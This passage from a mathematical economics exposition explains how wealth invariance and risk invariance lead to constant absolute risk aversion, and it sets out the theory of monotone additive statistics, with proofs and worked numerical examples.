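Wealth invariance also leads to CARA, by a shorter route. If a sure change of w never alters her ranking, then u(x + w), viewed as a function of x, must rank gambles as u does. There must therefore be numbers α(w) and β(w), with α(w) positive, such that

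u(x + w) = α(w)u(x) + β(w).

For smooth u, differentiating twice with respect to x gives u'(x + w) = α(w)u'(x) and u''(x + w) = α(w)u''(x). Dividing the second equation by the first shows that u''/u' is the same at x + w as at x, so absolute risk aversion is constant. Functions like the quadratic and sinh don't have to be eliminated here, as they do for mean-zero risks, because a sure change affects utility through u', whereas a small mean-zero risk acts only through u'' and higher derivatives.

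Smoothness is again unnecessary. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, needs the result for a model of people who doubt their own probability estimates, and obtains it from known solutions of the equation above, a generalised form of Pexider's equation. When wealth can take any value, an elementary argument is also available. Choose the zero point of utility so that u(0) = 0. Setting x to zero shows that β(w) = u(w), so

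u(x + w) = α(w)u(x) + u(w).

The left side stays the same if x and w change places, so the right side must too. Rearranging shows that (α(x) − 1)/u(x) has the same value, κ, for every nonzero x. If κ is zero, α is always 1 and u(x + w) = u(x) + u(w). The only increasing functions with this property are linear. If κ is not zero, α(x) = 1 + κu(x), and substituting this into the equation gives α(x + w) = α(x)α(w). A positive, strictly monotonic function with this property is exponential. Since u is (α − 1)/κ, it is an exponential function plus a constant.

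Harvey (1987), in *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes*, traces the theorem to Johann Pfanzagl's work of 1959 and, in different forms, to Pratt and Arrow. Pfanzagl called his condition the consistency axiom. In Harvey's restatement, a person who is indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes must remain indifferent when the same sum is added to or subtracted from all three amounts. Harvey requires this for a smaller set of gambles and derives the utility function without assuming it is continuous or differentiable.

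Some of the mathematics is older than expected utility theory in its modern form. Around 1930, Mitio Nagumo and Andrey Kolmogorov independently asked which ways of averaging a list of numbers deserve to be called a mean. They showed that a few natural requirements lead to

f⁻¹[(f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))/n]

for some continuous, increasing or decreasing function f. With f as the utility function, this is the certainty equivalent of a gamble in which each number is equally likely. Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, describe how Bruno de Finetti extended the theorem and how this work anticipated later theories of rational choice. Asking which of these means rise by w when every number rises by w amounts to asking which utility functions are wealth invariant, and the answer is the same: f must be linear or exponential.

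The theorem relies most on associativity, which requires that replacing some of the numbers by their own mean leave the overall mean unchanged. The median violates this requirement. For example, the median of 0, 0, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, but replacing 3, 4 and 5 by their own median, 4, raises the overall median to 4. This is why the median can satisfy wealth invariance without being a CARA certainty equivalent.

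A change of variable turns the theorem into several others that had separate proofs. Replacing wealth by its logarithm turns adding a constant into multiplying by a constant, and CARA into constant relative risk aversion, under which a person's choices stay the same when all her possible levels of final wealth change by the same percentage. Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues (2013), in *Compound Invariance Implies Prospect Theory for Simple Prospects*, show that a further substitution gives Drazen Prelec's well-known formula for how people distort probabilities.

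### Why the two conditions coincide

Under expected utility with u increasing, wealth invariance and risk invariance are therefore equivalent, since each holds exactly when u is CARA. We can also show that wealth invariance implies risk invariance without using the form of u. Suppose a wealth-invariant person prefers X to Y. She then prefers X + z to Y + z for each possible outcome z of the background risk. Her expected utility from X + Z is the average of her expected utilities from X + z over those outcomes, and likewise for Y, so she prefers X + Z to Y + Z. The median fails risk invariance because the median of X + Z is not generally the average of the medians of X + z.

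There is no similarly short argument from risk invariance back to wealth invariance. Her ranking of X + Z and Y + Z depends on an average over the values of Z, so it does not determine her ranking of X + z and Y + z for any particular z. The quadratic, for example, satisfies risk invariance but not wealth invariance. Deriving wealth invariance also requires monotonicity over all levels of wealth and the skewed risk. Mu and colleagues note that this direction appears to be less well known.

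The equivalence implies that, under expected utility, no increasing utility function on the whole real line describes a person who becomes less risk-averse as she gets richer but ignores mean-zero uncertainty about her wealth.

### When wealth has limits

Many models restrict wealth to an interval, for example because wealth must be positive or because the analyst cares only about a certain range. The two invariance conditions then apply only to sure changes and background risks that keep every outcome within that interval.

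Wealth invariance still implies that utility is linear or exponential when the domain is an interval. Harvey states the result for an interval. Strzalecki handles bounded intervals with a 2005 theorem by János Aczél, which solves the equation for u(x + w) when it holds only for x and x + w inside the interval.

Risk invariance, by contrast, no longer implies CARA. The derivation of u'' = ku + l uses only small risks, so for smooth u it still holds at every point inside the interval. Small skewed risks still rule out mixtures of two exponentials, and they also rule out sines and cosines, some of which are increasing over a short enough range. But quadratics are no longer ruled out. They fail on the whole line only because they aren't increasing everywhere, and the turning point can lie outside the interval. With wealth between zero and $5,000, the function x − 0.0001x² is increasing and concave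 and satisfies risk invariance for every permitted background risk. It still violates wealth invariance, so the two conditions are no longer equivalent.

A concave quadratic can increase over the whole range of wealth only if wealth has an upper limit. If wealth cannot fall below zero but can rise without bound, the only quadratics that always increase are convex, and they describe someone who seeks risk. So if wealth has only a lower limit, CARA is the only possibility for a risk-averse person with a smooth utility function.

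## Certainty equivalents unaffected by wealth and background risk

Under expected utility, a person who prefers more money to less and satisfies both wealth invariance and risk invariance must have CARA preferences. Without expected utility, the two conditions allow many other preferences, all of them built from CARA preferences. Assume that the decision maker satisfies both conditions and likes X at least as much as Y whenever X first-order dominates Y. Assume also that her preferences are continuous, so that every gamble has a certainty equivalent.

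### From invariance to addition

As before, the two invariance conditions together give C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y) for independent gambles X and Y, because she can replace each gamble in turn with its certainty equivalent. Her certainty equivalent is therefore what Mu and colleagues call a monotone additive statistic, a rule that assigns a number to each gamble, respects first-order dominance, assigns each sure amount its own value, and is additive over independent gambles. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by such a statistic satisfies both conditions, because an independent background risk adds the same number to the value of every option.

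Additivity alone allows many rules. The variances of independent gambles add up, and so do their third central moments, which measure skewness. One could therefore value every gamble at its mean minus ½r times its variance, and independent background risk would never matter. But with r = 0.001, a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $10,000 has a mean of $100 and a variance of 990,000, so the rule values it at −$395. A person who followed the rule would refuse the ticket even though it cannot lose money. Respect for dominance excludes this rule and nearly all other additive rules.

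### Averages of CARA certainty equivalents

In the version of their paper that *Econometrica* published in 2024, Mu and colleagues prove that a rule for valuing bounded gambles is a monotone additive statistic if and only if it has the form

C(X) = ∫ C_r(X) dμ(r).

The measure μ spreads a total weight of one over the coefficients r from minus infinity to infinity, including both ends. C_r is the gamble's best outcome at minus infinity and its worst outcome at infinity. If μ puts weight on only finitely many coefficients, the integral is an ordinary weighted average. The weights are unique, so two people with different weights value at least one gamble differently.

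All these averages qualify because each C_r respects dominance and adds up over independent gambles, and averaging preserves both properties. It is harder to show that nothing else qualifies.

Suppose the decision maker puts half the weight on r = 0.001 and half on r = 0.01. The coin toss (win $120 or lose $100) is worth $3.96 at the lower coefficient and −$41.19 at the higher one, so she values it at −$18.62. The table adds the independent bet to win or lose $1,000 and also shows a rule that averages the mean and the worst outcome.

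| Weights | Coin toss | $1,000 bet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on r = 0.001 | $3.96 | −$433.78 | −$429.82 |
| All on r = 0.01 | −$41.19 | −$930.69 | −$971.88 |
| Half on each of these | −$18.62 | −$682.23 | −$700.85 |
| Half on the mean, half on the worst outcome | −$45.00 | −$500.00 | −$545.00 |

In every row the last figure is the sum of the other two, to the cent.

One can think of such a person as a committee of CARA members who average their certainty equivalents. It matters that they average amounts of money and not utilities. Suppose that she instead maximised the expected value of

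u(x) = −1,000 exp(−0.001x) − 100 exp(−0.01x),

in which the two exponentials have the same slope at zero wealth. She would value the coin toss at −$22.07 if she had nothing and at $3.96 if she had $1,000, because the more cautious exponential flattens out quickly as wealth rises. Averaging utilities keeps her within expected utility but makes her choices depend on wealth and on background risk.

No single coefficient reproduces the half-and-half valuations. For very small gambles, Pratt's approximation applies to each C_r, so she acts as if her coefficient were the ordinary average, 0.0055. Her value for the coin toss corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.0050. She values a toss a hundred times as large at −$9,618.77, which corresponds to about 0.0018. She is therefore less averse to large risks than an analyst who assumed CARA would predict from her choices between small ones.

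The theorem concerns bounded gambles. Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019) prove in *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* that if gambles can have heavy enough tails, the mean is the only rule left. Only the mean is additive for dependent gambles as well as independent ones, a result that Mu and colleagues trace to Bruno de Finetti.

### Why adding noise can settle a comparison

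The proof begins with pairs of gambles that first-order dominance does not rank. Mu and colleagues give the example of a gamble X that pays 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0, and a gamble Y that is equally likely to take any value between −3/5 and 2/5. X does not dominate Y, even though it looks much better, because the chance of getting more than 0 is 1/3 with X and 2/5 with Y.

We now add an independent fair bet Z that wins or loses 1/5. As the threshold rises, the chance that X + Z exceeds it changes only at −1/5, 1/5, 4/5 and 6/5, while the chance that Y + Z exceeds it falls steadily. So we only need to compare the two chances at those four points.

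| Threshold | Chance that X + Z exceeds it | Chance that Y + Z exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| −1/5 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4/5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 6/5 | 0 | 0 |

X + Z dominates Y + Z. Adding the bet Z replaces the comparison at each threshold with the average of the comparisons 1/5 below and 1/5 above it. X falls short of Y only at thresholds between 0 and 1/15, and by at most 1/15, so whenever an average includes a shortfall, X's larger advantage at the other threshold outweighs it.

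If X + Z dominates Y + Z, anyone with a monotone additive rule must value X at least as highly as Y. Monotonicity gives C(X + Z) ≥ C(Y + Z), additivity turns this into C(X) + C(Z) ≥ C(Y) + C(Z), and C(Z) cancels. This holds even if they don't face the background risk Z, as long as they would rank the gambles consistently if they did.

### Which comparisons noise can settle

If C_r(X) is below C_r(Y) for some r, no bounded independent Z can make X + Z dominate Y + Z. Each C_r is itself a monotone additive rule, so dominance would require C_r(X) to be at least C_r(Y). The main technical result of Mu and colleagues is nearly the converse. Such a Z exists if C_r(X) is greater than C_r(Y) for every r, including the two infinite values.

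They construct Z from a normal distribution with mean zero and a very large variance V. Let D(x) be the chance that X exceeds x minus the chance that Y does. With density h for the noise, the corresponding difference between X + Z and Y + Z at a threshold y is

∫ D(x) h(y − x) dx.

Up to a constant, the normal density h(y − x) is the product of three factors:

exp(−y²/2V) × exp(xy/V) × exp(−x²/2V).

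The leading factor is positive and does not depend on x, so it cannot affect the sign of the integral. The last factor is close to 1 for every x that matters, because X and Y are bounded and V is large. This leaves the middle factor. Writing r for −y/V and integrating by parts gives

∫ D(x) exp(−rx) dx = (E[exp(−rY)] − E[exp(−rX)])/r,

which is positive exactly when C_r(X) is greater than C_r(Y). (At r = 0 it is the difference between the means.) Each threshold thus corresponds to one CARA decision maker. Low thresholds correspond to risk-averse ones, for whom bad outcomes matter most, and high thresholds to risk-seeking ones. If all of them prefer X, then X + Z is ahead at every threshold.

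At extreme thresholds, r is so far from zero that only the best or worst outcomes matter, so the proof uses the assumption that X has both a higher maximum and a higher minimum than Y. A normal distribution is unbounded, so the last step cuts off its tails far enough out to preserve the dominance.

If C_r(X) is at least as high as C_r(Y) for every r, but equal for some r, adding a cent to X makes every inequality strict. The argument for strict inequalities then applies, so X plus a cent is worth at least as much as Y. The same holds for any smaller positive amount, so X itself is worth at least as much as Y.

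Another argument uses repetition instead of noise. Guillaume Aubrun and Ion Nechita showed in 2008 that if C_r(X) is greater than C_r(Y) for every r, the total of n independent copies of X dominates the total of n independent copies of Y once n is large enough. Under additivity, n copies are worth n times as much as one, so X must be worth at least as much as Y.

### From comparisons to weights

Both routes show that the value of a gamble depends only on C_r(X) as a function of r, and that raising this function at every r never lowers the value. It remains to show that the value is a weighted average of C_r(X) over r.

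Suppose a rule assigns a value to every finite list of numbers. It is a familiar result that the rule must be a weighted average of the entries if it gives the sum of two lists the sum of their values, never falls when an entry rises, and gives a list of identical entries their common value. The rule for curves has the same three properties. Adding independent gambles adds their curves, higher curves have higher values, and a sure amount c has a flat curve at height c and the value c.

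Actual gambles produce only some of the continuous curves, so Mu and colleagues extend the rule in stages. Because n copies of X multiply the curve by n, the rule extends to fractions of curves. Curves that are never more than ε apart have values at most ε apart, so the rule also extends to limits of curves. Mu and colleagues next extend it to differences between curves and then, using a 1937 theorem by Leonid Kantorovich, to all continuous curves. By the Riesz representation theorem, if a linear rule on these curves never assigns a negative number to a curve that is nowhere negative, it is an integral against some set of non-negative weights. Since a flat curve at height 1 has the value 1, the weights add up to one.

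### Actuaries and additive premiums

Actuaries reached part of this result earlier, from the insurer's side. A premium principle is a rule for what to charge for taking on a random loss L. An insurer with CARA preferences breaks even in expected utility by charging (1/r) ln E[exp(rL)], so with r = 0.01 it needs $1.70 to cover a 1% chance of losing $100. Under this rule, premiums for independent risks add, so a thousand independent policies like this one require $1,704 in total. This is questionable for a business that depends on pooling risks, because a larger pool never justifies a lower premium per policy.

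Hans Gerber and Marc Goovaerts wrote on the representation of additive premium principles in 1981. In 2004 Goovaerts, Rob Kaas, Roger Laeven and Qihe Tang assumed further that X is worth at least as much as Y whenever C_r(X) is at least C_r(Y) for every r, and showed that additive rules satisfying this assumption are weighted averages of CARA certainty equivalents. They left open whether any other additive rules exist.

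The assumption is much stronger than respect for first-order dominance, because it requires a preference to follow every ranking on which all CARA decision makers agree. In the example above, these decision makers all prefer the one-in-three chance of 1 to the uniform gamble, although neither gamble dominates the other. Mu and colleagues answer the open question by using the noise argument to derive the assumption from dominance and additivity.

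### Recovering the weights from choices

The proof that the weights are unique suggests a way to measure them in principle. One would find the share of a loss of n dollars that the decision maker would pay to insure fully against it when its probability is exp(−bn). As n grows, this share approaches 0 for a CARA decision maker whose coefficient is below b, and 1 − b/r for one whose coefficient r is above b. Someone who averages over coefficients pays the average of these shares, and the way this average changes with b determines her weight on every positive coefficient. Unlikely large gains identify the weights on negative coefficients in the same way, and any remaining weight is on the mean.

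The same gambles show how extreme these preferences can be. If b = 0.002, a loss of $10,000 has a probability of about two in a billion. The decision maker with half her weight on r = 0.001 and half on r = 0.01 would pay about $4,000 to avoid it. Someone with r = 0.01 alone would pay $8,000, so the problem comes from the high coefficient rather than from averaging. Averaging reduces the payment but doesn't remove the problem, because any weight on a high coefficient contributes in proportion.

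### Risk aversion and its degrees

A monotone additive rule is risk-averse, meaning that it never values a gamble above its mean, exactly when it puts no weight on negative coefficients. A rule with no such weight is risk-averse because C_r falls as r rises and equals the mean at r = 0. Conversely, any weight on a negative coefficient, however small, makes the rule value some gamble above its mean. For example, someone who puts 99% of the weight on r = 0.01 and 1% on r = −0.01 would value a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $10,000 at $90.80, although its mean is $1.

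Outside expected utility, a person who never values a gamble above its mean may still like some mean-preserving spreads. Mu and colleagues note that this cannot happen with monotone additive rules. If a rule puts no weight on negative coefficients, every C_r in its average respects second-order dominance, so the average does too.

One person is more risk-averse than another if she never gives a gamble a higher certainty equivalent than the other does. Shifting weight towards higher coefficients always makes a person more risk-averse, but one person can be more risk-averse than another without such a shift. For example, one person has r = 0.002, and a second puts a quarter of the weight on r = 0.001 and three-quarters on r = 0.003. Neither person's weights can be reached from the other's by shifting weight towards higher coefficients, yet the second person is more risk-averse. The second values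 the coin toss at −$4.88 and the first values it at −$2.00. At a hundred times the stakes, both value it at −$9,653.43.

The long shots that identify the weights can also be used to compare two people's risk aversion. Ann is more risk-averse than Bob if and only if, for every b, in the limit as n grows, she would pay at least as large a share of the unlikely loss as he would to insure against it, and she values the unlikely gain at no larger a share of its size than he does. If these comparisons hold for the two types of gamble, Ann is more risk-averse than Bob on all gambles.

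Putting weight on both positive and negative coefficients makes a person risk-averse about some gambles and risk-seeking about others. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage pointed out in 1948 that many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Suppose someone puts half the weight on r = 0.01 and half on r = −0.01. A 1% chance of losing $100 is worth −$1.17 to her, so she would pay $1 to insure against it. A 1% chance of winning $100 is worth $1.17, so she would also pay $1 for the ticket. The utility function sinh(sx) produces a similar mixture within expected utility, but skewed background risks change its valuations, while no independent background risk changes the weighted average's valuations.

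### What brings back a single coefficient

Expected utility rests on the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles. Under this axiom, a person who likes X at least as much as Y must also like a lottery that gives X with some probability and Z otherwise at least as much as the same lottery with Y in place of X. This is quite different from ignoring a background risk, which is added to whatever gamble she chose, whereas in a mixture she sometimes gets Z instead of that gamble.

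Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Supplement to “Monotone Additive Statistics”*, prove that a monotone additive rule satisfies the independence axiom if and only if all the weight is on one coefficient. That gives CARA again, together with the limiting cases of ranking gambles by their best or worst outcome. (The limiting cases fail if strict preferences must also survive mixing.)

With two coefficients, mixing both options with the same third outcome can reverse a preference. The person with half her weight on r = 0.001 and half on r = 0.01 would rather lose $18 for certain than take the coin toss, which is worth −$18.62 to her. Now suppose that another fair coin decides whether she gets what she chose or loses $1,000 instead. The resulting lottery is worth −$774.87 to her if she chose the coin toss and −$777.84 if she chose to lose $18, so she now prefers the coin toss. At r = 0.01,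 the possible loss of $1,000 dominates the expectation, and her choice makes less than a cent of difference. At r = 0.001, it still makes a difference of $5.94 in favour of the coin toss.

Betweenness is a weaker axiom that many theories outside expected utility retain. It requires that if a person is indifferent between X and Y, she is also indifferent between Y and any lottery over the two, and that she is indifferent to such a lottery only in that case. Mu and colleagues prove that the monotone additive rules with this property are those of the form

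C(X) = (ln E[exp(sX)] − ln E[exp(−rX)])/(r + s),

with r and s not negative. If s is zero, this is CARA with coefficient r. If r is zero, it is CARA with the risk-seeking coefficient −s, and as both approach zero it becomes the mean. Otherwise it is an average over one positive coefficient, r, and one negative coefficient, −s, with weights in proportion to their sizes. The buyer of insurance and lottery tickets belongs to this family, with r and s both equal to 0.01.

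These rules satisfy betweenness because C(X) equals a given number c exactly when

E[exp(sX) − exp((r + s)c) exp(−rX)] = 0.

The left side is an expected value, so if it is zero for X and for Y, it is zero for every lottery over them. To show that other averages fail, the proof mixes long-shot gambles with their certainty equivalents. This rules out more than one positive or more than one negative coefficient, and a further calculation determines the weights.

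Every two-coefficient rule in this family puts weight on a negative coefficient, so none of them is risk-averse. For a risk-averse person who ignores all independent risks, betweenness therefore implies CARA, as the independence axiom does. Any other risk-averse person who ignores those risks is not always indifferent between two equally good options and a lottery over them. The person with coefficients 0.001 and 0.01 is indifferent between the coin toss and losing $18.62, but a fair lottery over the two is worth −$18.97 to her, so she would pay 35 cents to avoid the lottery.

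## Risk-averse preferences that ignore only mean-zero background risk

The weighted averages of CARA certainty equivalents ignore sure changes in wealth as well as background risk, so they cannot describe a person who takes more risks as she gets richer. Expected utility cannot describe her either if she also ignores mean-zero background risk and her wealth can take any value. Other preferences can respond to wealth and still ignore such risks, as the ranking by the cube of the mean plus C_r(X) showed. The 2021 version of *Monotone Additive Statistics* characterises the risk-averse preferences that ignore mean-zero background risk.

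### The theorem

Theorem 5 of that version starts from four axioms about how a person ranks bounded gambles:

- **Continuity.** If she strictly prefers X to Y, she still does after any small enough change in their payoffs.
- **Risk invariance.** Independent background risk with mean zero never changes her ranking.
- **Respect for second-order dominance.** She likes X at least as much as Y whenever X second-order dominates Y.
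- **Large fair bets are arbitrarily bad.** An even chance of winning or losing c, with any sure amount added, is worse than any given gamble once c is large enough.

Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if she ranks gambles by a number of the form

V(X) = v(E[X]) + ∫ C_r(X) dμ(r).

Here v is a continuous function that never decreases, and μ spreads a total weight of one over the positive coefficients r, including infinity. The integral is an average like those described in the last section, except that it puts no weight on the mean, which has its own term.

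V ignores mean-zero background risk for the same reason that the ranking by the cube of the mean plus C_r(X) does. The risk leaves the mean unchanged and changes the integral by the same amount for every option. V also respects second-order dominance, because the mean and every C_r with positive r do. For a fair bet of c dollars, C_r is −(1/r) ln cosh(rc). This is close to −c + (ln 2)/r when c is large, so it falls without limit as c grows.

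The formula is easier to interpret after separating the mean from the risk. Let m be the mean of X, and define its risk charge as

D(X) = m − ∫ C_r(X) dμ(r).

The charge D(X) is the risk premium she would demand if v were constant. Adding a sure amount to X does not change the charge, and the charge for a sum of independent gambles is the sum of their charges. Since V(X) = m + v(m) − D(X), the increase in mean needed to offset one more unit of charge can depend on how much money she expects to have, but not on how much risk she already bears.

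### How risk aversion can fall with expected wealth

A sure amount c has no risk charge, so its value is c + v(c). The risk premium d of a gamble with mean m therefore solves

[m + v(m)] − [(m − d) + v(m − d)] = D(X).

If v is constant, the premium equals the charge. If v rises, lowering the mean by a dollar reduces V by more than one unit, so a premium smaller than the charge is enough to match it.

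For a small risk with variance σ², Pratt's approximation applies to each C_r, and the charge is about ½Rσ², where R is the average of r under μ. Suppose that R is finite and v is differentiable. The left side of the equation is then about (1 + v'(m))d, which gives

d ≈ ½σ² × R/(1 + v'(m)).

Her local risk aversion at mean m is thus R/(1 + v'(m)). It decreases with m wherever v is convex and increases with m wherever v is concave. It can't exceed R, because v never decreases. Within that limit, it can be any continuous, positive function A(m), obtained by setting v'(m) = R/A(m) − 1.

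This makes it possible to imitate the decision maker with logarithmic utility and $1,000. If her wealth changes by x dollars, her absolute risk aversion becomes 1/(1,000 + x). Putting all the weight on r = 0.001 and setting v(x) = x²/2,000 for positive x reproduces this coefficient exactly, since v'(x) = x/1,000. For negative x, this formula would make v decrease as x rises, so we set v to zero there. Local risk aversion then stays at 0.001 when the mean is negative.

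A fair coin toss to win or lose $100 has a risk charge of 1,000 ln cosh(0.1), or $4.99. Because the mean is zero, this is also the premium. Adding a sure $1,000 makes V equal to 500 + 1,000 − 4.99, or 1,495.01. The equivalent sure amount c satisfies c + c²/2,000 = 1,495.01, so c is $997.50. The premium falls to $2.50, about half, because 1 + v'(1,000) is 2.

An independent background risk of winning or losing $500 has a charge of $120.11. It lowers V by that amount whether she takes the coin toss or a sure sum in its place, so neither premium changes. The person with logarithmic utility demands almost the same premiums when she has no background risk, but higher ones when she does:

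| Premium for the $100 coin toss | Nothing added | With a sure $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separable preference, no background risk | $4.99 | $2.50 |
| Separable preference, $500 background risk | $4.99 | $2.50 |
| Logarithmic utility, no background risk | $5.01 | $2.50 |
| Logarithmic utility, $500 background risk | $8.43 | $2.84 |

An analyst who observed only small-stakes choices by people without background risk could hardly tell the two apart. Larger stakes would make them somewhat easier to distinguish. For the $500 bet on its own, the premiums are $120.11 and $133.97.

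Under the separable preference, her premium depends on her expected wealth, which can include money she may never receive. Suppose she has an even chance of inheriting $2,000. This raises her expected wealth by $1,000 and adds a mean-zero risk that she ignores, so her premium for the $100 coin toss falls from $4.99 to $2.50. It returns to $4.99 if she learns that she will inherit nothing, and drops to $1.66 if she learns that she will inherit the money.

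### The place of CARA within the family

V is wealth invariant exactly when v is affine, meaning that its graph is a straight line. If v has slope k everywhere, the equation for the premium reduces to (1 + k)d = D(X), so the premium does not depend on the mean. Conversely, if V is wealth invariant, a given risk X has the same premium d at every mean, so m + v(m) rises by D(X) over every interval of length d. Fair bets of different sizes produce premiums of every positive size, so m + v(m) rises equally over any two intervals of equal length, and v must be affine.

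Dividing V by 1 + k then gives one of the weighted averages from the last section, with weight k/(1 + k) on the mean. For example, taking v(x) = x and putting all of μ at infinity gives the rule that averages the mean and the worst outcome. The mean-zero condition allows v to be curved, but the stronger condition, invariance to every independent risk, does not.

V ranks gambles by expected utility only if v is constant and μ puts all its weight on one finite r. An expected-utility maximiser who always prefers more money and satisfies risk invariance must be CARA. Her preferences are then wealth invariant, so v is affine and all the weight is on a single coefficient. The theorem requires some weight on positive coefficients, so the mean gets no weight and v is constant.

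The numerical example shows how a curved v conflicts with the independence axiom. With no sure money added, the person is indifferent between the $100 coin toss and a sure loss of $4.99. Now suppose she gets either the option she chose or $2,000, depending on another fair coin toss. The lottery containing the original coin toss is worth $767.38 to her, and the one containing the sure loss is worth $765.97. The term C_r is the same for both lotteries, because a CARA person with r = 0.001 is also indifferent between the two original options. But the first lottery's mean is $2.50 higher, and v gives that difference extra value once the possible $2,000 has lifted both means well above zero.

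A curved v also creates a problem for anyone who makes several decisions separately. Suppose someone faces two choices. In one, she can lose $4 for certain or take the $100 coin toss, and she accepts the sure loss. In the other, she can have $997 for certain or $1,000 plus an independent $100 coin toss, and she takes the toss because she values that option at $997.50. Together, her choices give her $996 plus a fair bet of $100. The two options she rejected would have given her $997 plus a fair bet of $100, which is better by a dollar whatever happens.

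Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in 2009 that people who decide in this way can end up with dominated combinations whenever their preferences are not wealth invariant. The published version of Mu and colleagues' paper completes the result for two people, or one person with two decisions, choosing between independent gambles. Under mild assumptions (continuity and a preference for more sure money), the combined choices are never first-order dominated if and only if both decisions use the same weighted average of CARA certainty equivalents. Someone with a curved v can avoid dominated combinations only by considering her decisions together, at least enough to keep track of her overall expected wealth.

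### Counting risks in unit bets

The proof of the representation begins with mean-zero gambles. It uses a fair bet to win or lose $1 as the unit and measures a mean-zero risk X by how many independent unit bets would be exactly as bad.

The number is always finite. If X never wins or loses more than c, a fair bet of c is a mean-preserving spread of X, so it is at least as bad. The total of n unit bets is a mean-preserving spread of the fair bet of c once the total's average distance from zero reaches c. That distance grows roughly as 0.8√n, so 160 unit bets are enough when c is 10. A unit bet must also be strictly worse than no bet. Otherwise, by risk invariance, any number of unit bets would be as good as no bet, and every large fair bet would be at least as good as no bet, which contradicts the fourth axiom.

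The count, written N(X), need not be a whole number. If three independent copies of X are as bad as seven unit bets, X has a count of 7/3, and comparisons with more copies can determine the count to any desired precision. The counts of independent risks add up by risk invariance, because she can exchange one risk for unit bets while treating the other as background risk.

The count also ranks mean-zero risks correctly. If X is strictly better than Y, then by continuity X plus a small enough fair bet is still better than Y. That small bet has a positive count, since enough copies of it are worse than a unit bet. X therefore has a strictly lower count than Y.

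For a CARA decision maker with coefficient r, one can calculate the count directly:

N_r(X) = ln E[exp(−rX)] / ln cosh r.

The denominator is the numerator's value for a unit bet. When r is 1, for example, a fair bet of $2 is as bad as 3.05 unit bets. As r grows, this number approaches 2, the ratio of the largest possible losses. As r approaches zero, it approaches 4, the ratio of the variances. In general, the limit N_0(X) is the variance of X, because a unit bet has a variance of 1.

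N_r(X) is also positive when r is negative. A risk-seeking CARA person likes both X and the unit bets, and N_r(X) is the number of unit bets she likes as much as X. As r goes to minus infinity, N_r(X) approaches the largest possible gain from X.

### When background noise ranks two mean-zero risks

Suppose that N_r(X) is below N_r(Y) for every r, including zero and both infinite values. Then some independent, mean-zero Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. As in the argument for first-order dominance, one can take Z to be normal noise with a very large variance and cut off its tails far from zero. Second-order dominance compares accumulated differences in probability rather than the differences themselves, so the calculation requires integrating by parts twice. The expression whose sign decides the comparison is now

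(E[exp(−rY)] − E[exp(−rX)])/r²,

which is positive for every nonzero r. At r = 0 it becomes half the difference between the variances. Negative coefficients matter here, even though the theorem concerns a risk-averse person, because exp(−rx) is a convex function of x whatever the sign of r. A mean-preserving spread raises the average of every convex function.

If she likes X + Z at least as much as Y + Z, risk invariance implies that she likes X at least as much as Y. So whenever every CARA count is lower for X than for Y, her own count is no higher for X. Now regard N_r(X) as a curve, with r on the horizontal axis. The value N(X) depends only on this curve and never falls when the whole curve rises. It adds up when curves do, and it is 1 for the unit bet, whose curve is flat at height 1. The argument that produced the averaging theorem then gives

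N(X) = ∫ N_r(X) dν(r),

where ν spreads a total weight of one over all r from minus infinity to infinity. Any weight at r = 0 is weight on the variance.

### Why the variance has to go

A person who penalizes variance satisfies all the requirements among gambles with mean zero. The proof compares gambles with different means to exclude her. A gamble that pays −1 with probability n/(n + 1) and n with probability 1/(n + 1) has mean zero and variance n.

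Since this gamble never loses more than $1, she must like it at least as much as a sure loss of $1. By the fourth axiom, that sure loss is better than some large fair bet, and hence than k unit bets for some finite k. So the gamble's count never exceeds k, however large n is. Any weight on the variance would make the count grow at least in proportion to n, so the weight on the variance must be zero.

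The same gamble rules out negative coefficients. When r is negative, the possible gain of n makes N_r grow without limit, so any weight on negative r would also push the count above k. When r is positive, the large but unlikely gain has little effect. Almost all of the probability is on −1, and N_r approaches r/ln cosh r as n grows. The average of r/ln cosh r under ν must therefore also be at most k.

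This last bound converts counts into certainty equivalents. From the definitions,

N_r(X) = −C_r(X) × r/ln cosh r,

so N(X) is an integral of −C_r(X) with a finite total weight. Dividing by the total weight turns the integral into an average, which is the risk charge D(X) for a mean-zero X. The bound is needed because the factor r/ln cosh r is about 2/r when r is small. Without it, the weight on the certainty equivalents could be infinite near r = 0, even with no weight on the variance itself.

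### From mean zero to every mean

Let X have mean m, and write it as m + X₀, where X₀ has mean zero. If m is negative, a sure m is worse than nothing but better than some large fair bet. By continuity, it is exactly as good as some fair bet W of intermediate size, which we can take to be independent of X₀. By risk invariance, she can treat X₀ as background risk and exchange the sure m for W, so X is exactly as good as W + X₀. The charge for this combination is D(W) + D(X₀). Since W depends only on m, the value of X separates into a part for its mean and a part for its risk.

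If m is positive, no mean-zero gamble is as good as a sure m. But the fourth axiom guarantees that there is a mean-zero gamble W large enough to cancel the gain, so that m + W is exactly as good as nothing. Adding X₀ to both sides shows that X + W is as good as X₀. The positive mean is therefore worth D(W), the charge that it offsets.

In both cases the value is g(m) − D(X₀), where g(m) is −D(W) if the mean is negative and D(W) if it is positive. D(X₀) equals m minus the average of C_r(X), and substituting this gives the formula for V with v(m) = g(m) − m.

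Gambles with unlikely but large prizes also show that v never decreases. Suppose two gambles each pay a − 1, except with a small probability p, when they pay a prize. The prizes are set so that the first gamble has mean a and the second has a higher mean b, so the second prize is larger. As p shrinks to zero, C_r approaches a − 1 for both gambles at every positive r, so their integrals become almost equal and the difference in V approaches v(b) − v(a). The second gamble always dominates the first, so this limit cannot be negative.

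### What the axioms exclude

Without continuity, a person could satisfy the other axioms by ranking gambles by C_r(X) and using the mean only to break ties. If two gambles had the same C_r, taking a cent from the one she preferred would reverse her choice, and no function V of the required form represents her preferences. Without risk invariance, expected-utility maximisers with utility x − exp(−x) satisfy the remaining axioms, and background risk makes them more risk-averse.

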